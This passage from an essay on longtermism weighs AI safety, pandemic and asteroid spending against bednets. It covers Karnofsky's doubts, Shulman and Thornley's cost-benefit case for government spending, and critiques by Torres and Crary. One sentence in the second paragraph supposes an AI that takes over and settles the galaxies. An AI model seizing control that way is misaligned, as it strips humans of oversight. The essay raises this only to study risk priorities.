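If space settlement and digital minds are ruled out, asteroid detection and pandemic work both do less good per dollar than bednets, and only AI spending does more. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI estimate, so their case without space settlement depends on their most speculative estimate of what money can achieve. That estimate could be much too high without changing the result, since AI spending would match bednets even if a billion dollars cut the risk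 by only one in 400 million. But that margin doesn't help a donor who can't tell whether the spending does good or harm.

They also use the example of AI to appeal to people who reject Bostrom's fourth premise and see no loss if happy people never exist. An AI that took over might settle the galaxies and create enormous numbers of minds. The population would then be large with or without a takeover, and most moral views imply that it matters how well its members live. Beckstead had similarly recommended thinking about AI as something that might lock the world into a particular path, rather than as one more global catastrophe.

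### Donors and careers

By 2014 the argument was affecting discussions about where to give. That year Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell Labs, which looked for promising causes for donors and later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) reported that many people had cited *Astronomical Waste* to him as evidence that reducing catastrophic risks does the most good.

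Karnofsky saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's claim about the size of the future and gave it some weight. But he thought it relied on predictions about the distant future that were supported by little except speculation, and that it would be irrational to let such an argument dominate his beliefs and actions.

Karnofsky also denied that accepting the argument would settle where to donate. He argued that the people who contributed most to the long-term future, such as those who developed the steam engine, mostly seem to have pursued nearer and more tangible goals. Work with visible results also teaches people what succeeds. And since Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, almost anything that makes people more capable might reduce existential risk. Karnofsky discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research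 Institute, an AI safety organization, and was told that Bostrom had never meant to recommend only work on specific catastrophes.

The appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because people who developed steam engines couldn't have destroyed humanity by accident, and a prevented disaster leaves much less evidence than a successful invention. Still, Karnofsky's caution is reasonable for a donor who has no good way to check whether long-term work is succeeding.

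Thinking about the far future changed his priorities. He wrote that he would otherwise probably have favoured helping poor people in developing countries, and would have been far more interested in animal welfare. Instead he became more interested in scientific research and catastrophic risk. By 2020, according to Greaves and MacAskill, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them.

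*Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, an EA Forum post, argues that giving the near term a fixed share of one's concern changes the burden of proof. A strong longtermist has a clear reason to support any measure expected to reduce existential risk, however slightly. Someone who divides her concern has to ask whether the measure does enough good to justify the sacrifices it requires of people today.

Greaves and MacAskill also applied their argument to careers. They imagined a graduate who could train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and concluded that AI safety would do more expected good, for the same reasons that apply to a donor. MacAskill had earlier co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

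Donors can also have reason to fund AI safety without counting future lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so a donor who uses these figures would have to count future lives to prefer AI safety. On Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate, the cost is only $1,250 per life, and a donor could prefer AI safety for the sake of present people alone. Gregory Lewis's estimate is about thirty times less favourable than Greaves and MacAskill's. How much future lives matter to a donor's choice therefore depends on very uncertain estimates.

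### What governments should pay

A donor can save a life for about $4,000, but the United States Department of Transportation values each American life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million. By government standards like this one, even measures that are less cost-effective than bednets can be excellent value.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this standard to argue for much more spending, even if future generations don't matter. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war, and get at least a 17 per cent chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. If the risk is constant, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

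They propose a package that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go on pandemics, for instance on prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new diseases. They allow up to $10 billion each for AI and nuclear weapons. They assume that the package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit in four steps:

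- The catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of all people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package passes even if nobody else counts.

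The 0.1-point reduction is the most important assumption. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On the assumptions above, the package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. If the risk is as high as they think, a 0.1-point cut would remove about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable. The same cut would require removing more than half of the risk if the true risk is a tenth as high.

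The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed, had already appealed to present interests in a policy report. It mentioned possible extinction, but also immediate harm and the fact that individual countries tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone.

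Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots" when governments apply it. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss could justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It could pay researchers to give up even slightly dangerous work, or fund underground colonies whose residents never leave. It might also delay cures that people alive now need. Voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists shouldn't ask for one.

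They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter. If governments have already paid for the best measures, extra spending reduces the risk by less.

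Cost-benefit analysis and longtermism still lead to some different priorities. Nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's prospects, so it ranks higher under cost-benefit analysis than under longtermism. Refuges that help a few survivors rebuild do little for most people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. At $5 a year from each American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

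The claim that the two policies are nearly equivalent is most doubtful where safety requires delay, because a total utilitarian would accept a far longer delay than existing people would. If the best way to make a technology safe is to postpone it for decades, cost-benefit analysis could reject the measure that reduces existential risk the most.

### Whether the reasoning could license harm

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, argued in 2021 that this way of thinking makes present suffering look trivial and could help powerful people justify atrocities. Someone might worry about this because, with 10²⁴ future lives at stake, a billion deaths count for no more than a one-in-a-quadrillion change in the risk of extinction. Torres also criticized a passage in Beckstead's thesis that suggests saving a life in a rich country is more important than saving one in a poor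 country, other things being equal, because richer people innovate and produce more.

Alice Crary, another philosopher, has made a more political criticism. She argues that longtermists draw attention away from the economic and political arrangements that harm people now, and that their approach favours the wealthy donors who benefit from those arrangements.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry that longtermism could justify atrocities by limiting the duty they defend. They hold that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. Giving to AI safety instead of another charity meets these conditions, but killing people fails the last one.

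They consider whether the French Revolution's Terror could have been justified if it led to liberal democracy. They reply that constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit, just as France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

This is a good defence of their own view, but a strict total utilitarian can't appeal to constraints that hold regardless of the consequences. She has to argue that atrocities make the future worse, for example by provoking wars and destroying the trust that countries need to manage shared dangers. That is usually true, but a ruler who wants an excuse may not believe it. Even if he accepts that there is nearly always a better way, he may go ahead if he is sure he has found an exception.

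Peter Singer, writing on Common Dreams (2021), proposed that people concentrate on ways of reducing extinction risk that also benefit those alive now and in the near future. This practical limit rules out the worst trade-offs without denying that extinction would be a terrible loss.

Shulman and Thornley accept part of the critics' point. They say that longtermists with too little accountability might use government to impose burdens on present people, and that fear of this could marginalize longtermism. They therefore want longtermists to commit, both in public and when lobbying privately, to policies based on cost-benefit analysis and on what citizens are willing to pay.

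A longtermist could also accept, on principle, limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help future people. Similarly, someone can think that foreigners matter as much as her fellow citizens without thinking that her government may take everything its citizens own to help foreigners. But unlike cost-benefit analysis, such limits don't tell a government how much risk reduction it should demand for each billion dollars it spends.

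None of this fully answers Crary. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people are currently willing to pay, and she objects to the arrangements that help determine who has money and power.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, who has criticized high estimates of the value of reducing risk. Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism opens the discussion. Later contributors include both supporters and opponents, such as Charlotte Unruh, who argues against a moral duty to make the future go best.

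Much of the debate is now about how widely longtermism applies. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks and a few kinds of decision. Someone can accept that case and still reject the wider view, feared by many critics, that the far future should govern nearly everything people do. Greaves and Tarsney also consider faster growth and space settlement as possible further priorities, so speed, which Bostrom's imagined utilitarian wanted in 2003, is now one candidate among several.

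Researchers also disagree about who should act on the argument. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest that the case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. They ask only that people give significant weight to very long-term effects when judging institutions, so their view conflicts less with Shulman and Thornley's than it seems to. A constitution, for example, can protect future generations without requiring extreme sacrifices from today's citizens.

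Among people who already accept that the far future matters, MacAskill's 2025 essays shifted attention from whether humanity survives to how good its future would be. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence instead made the harm from delay a central concern again, but this time the harm falls on people who are already alive and may die waiting.
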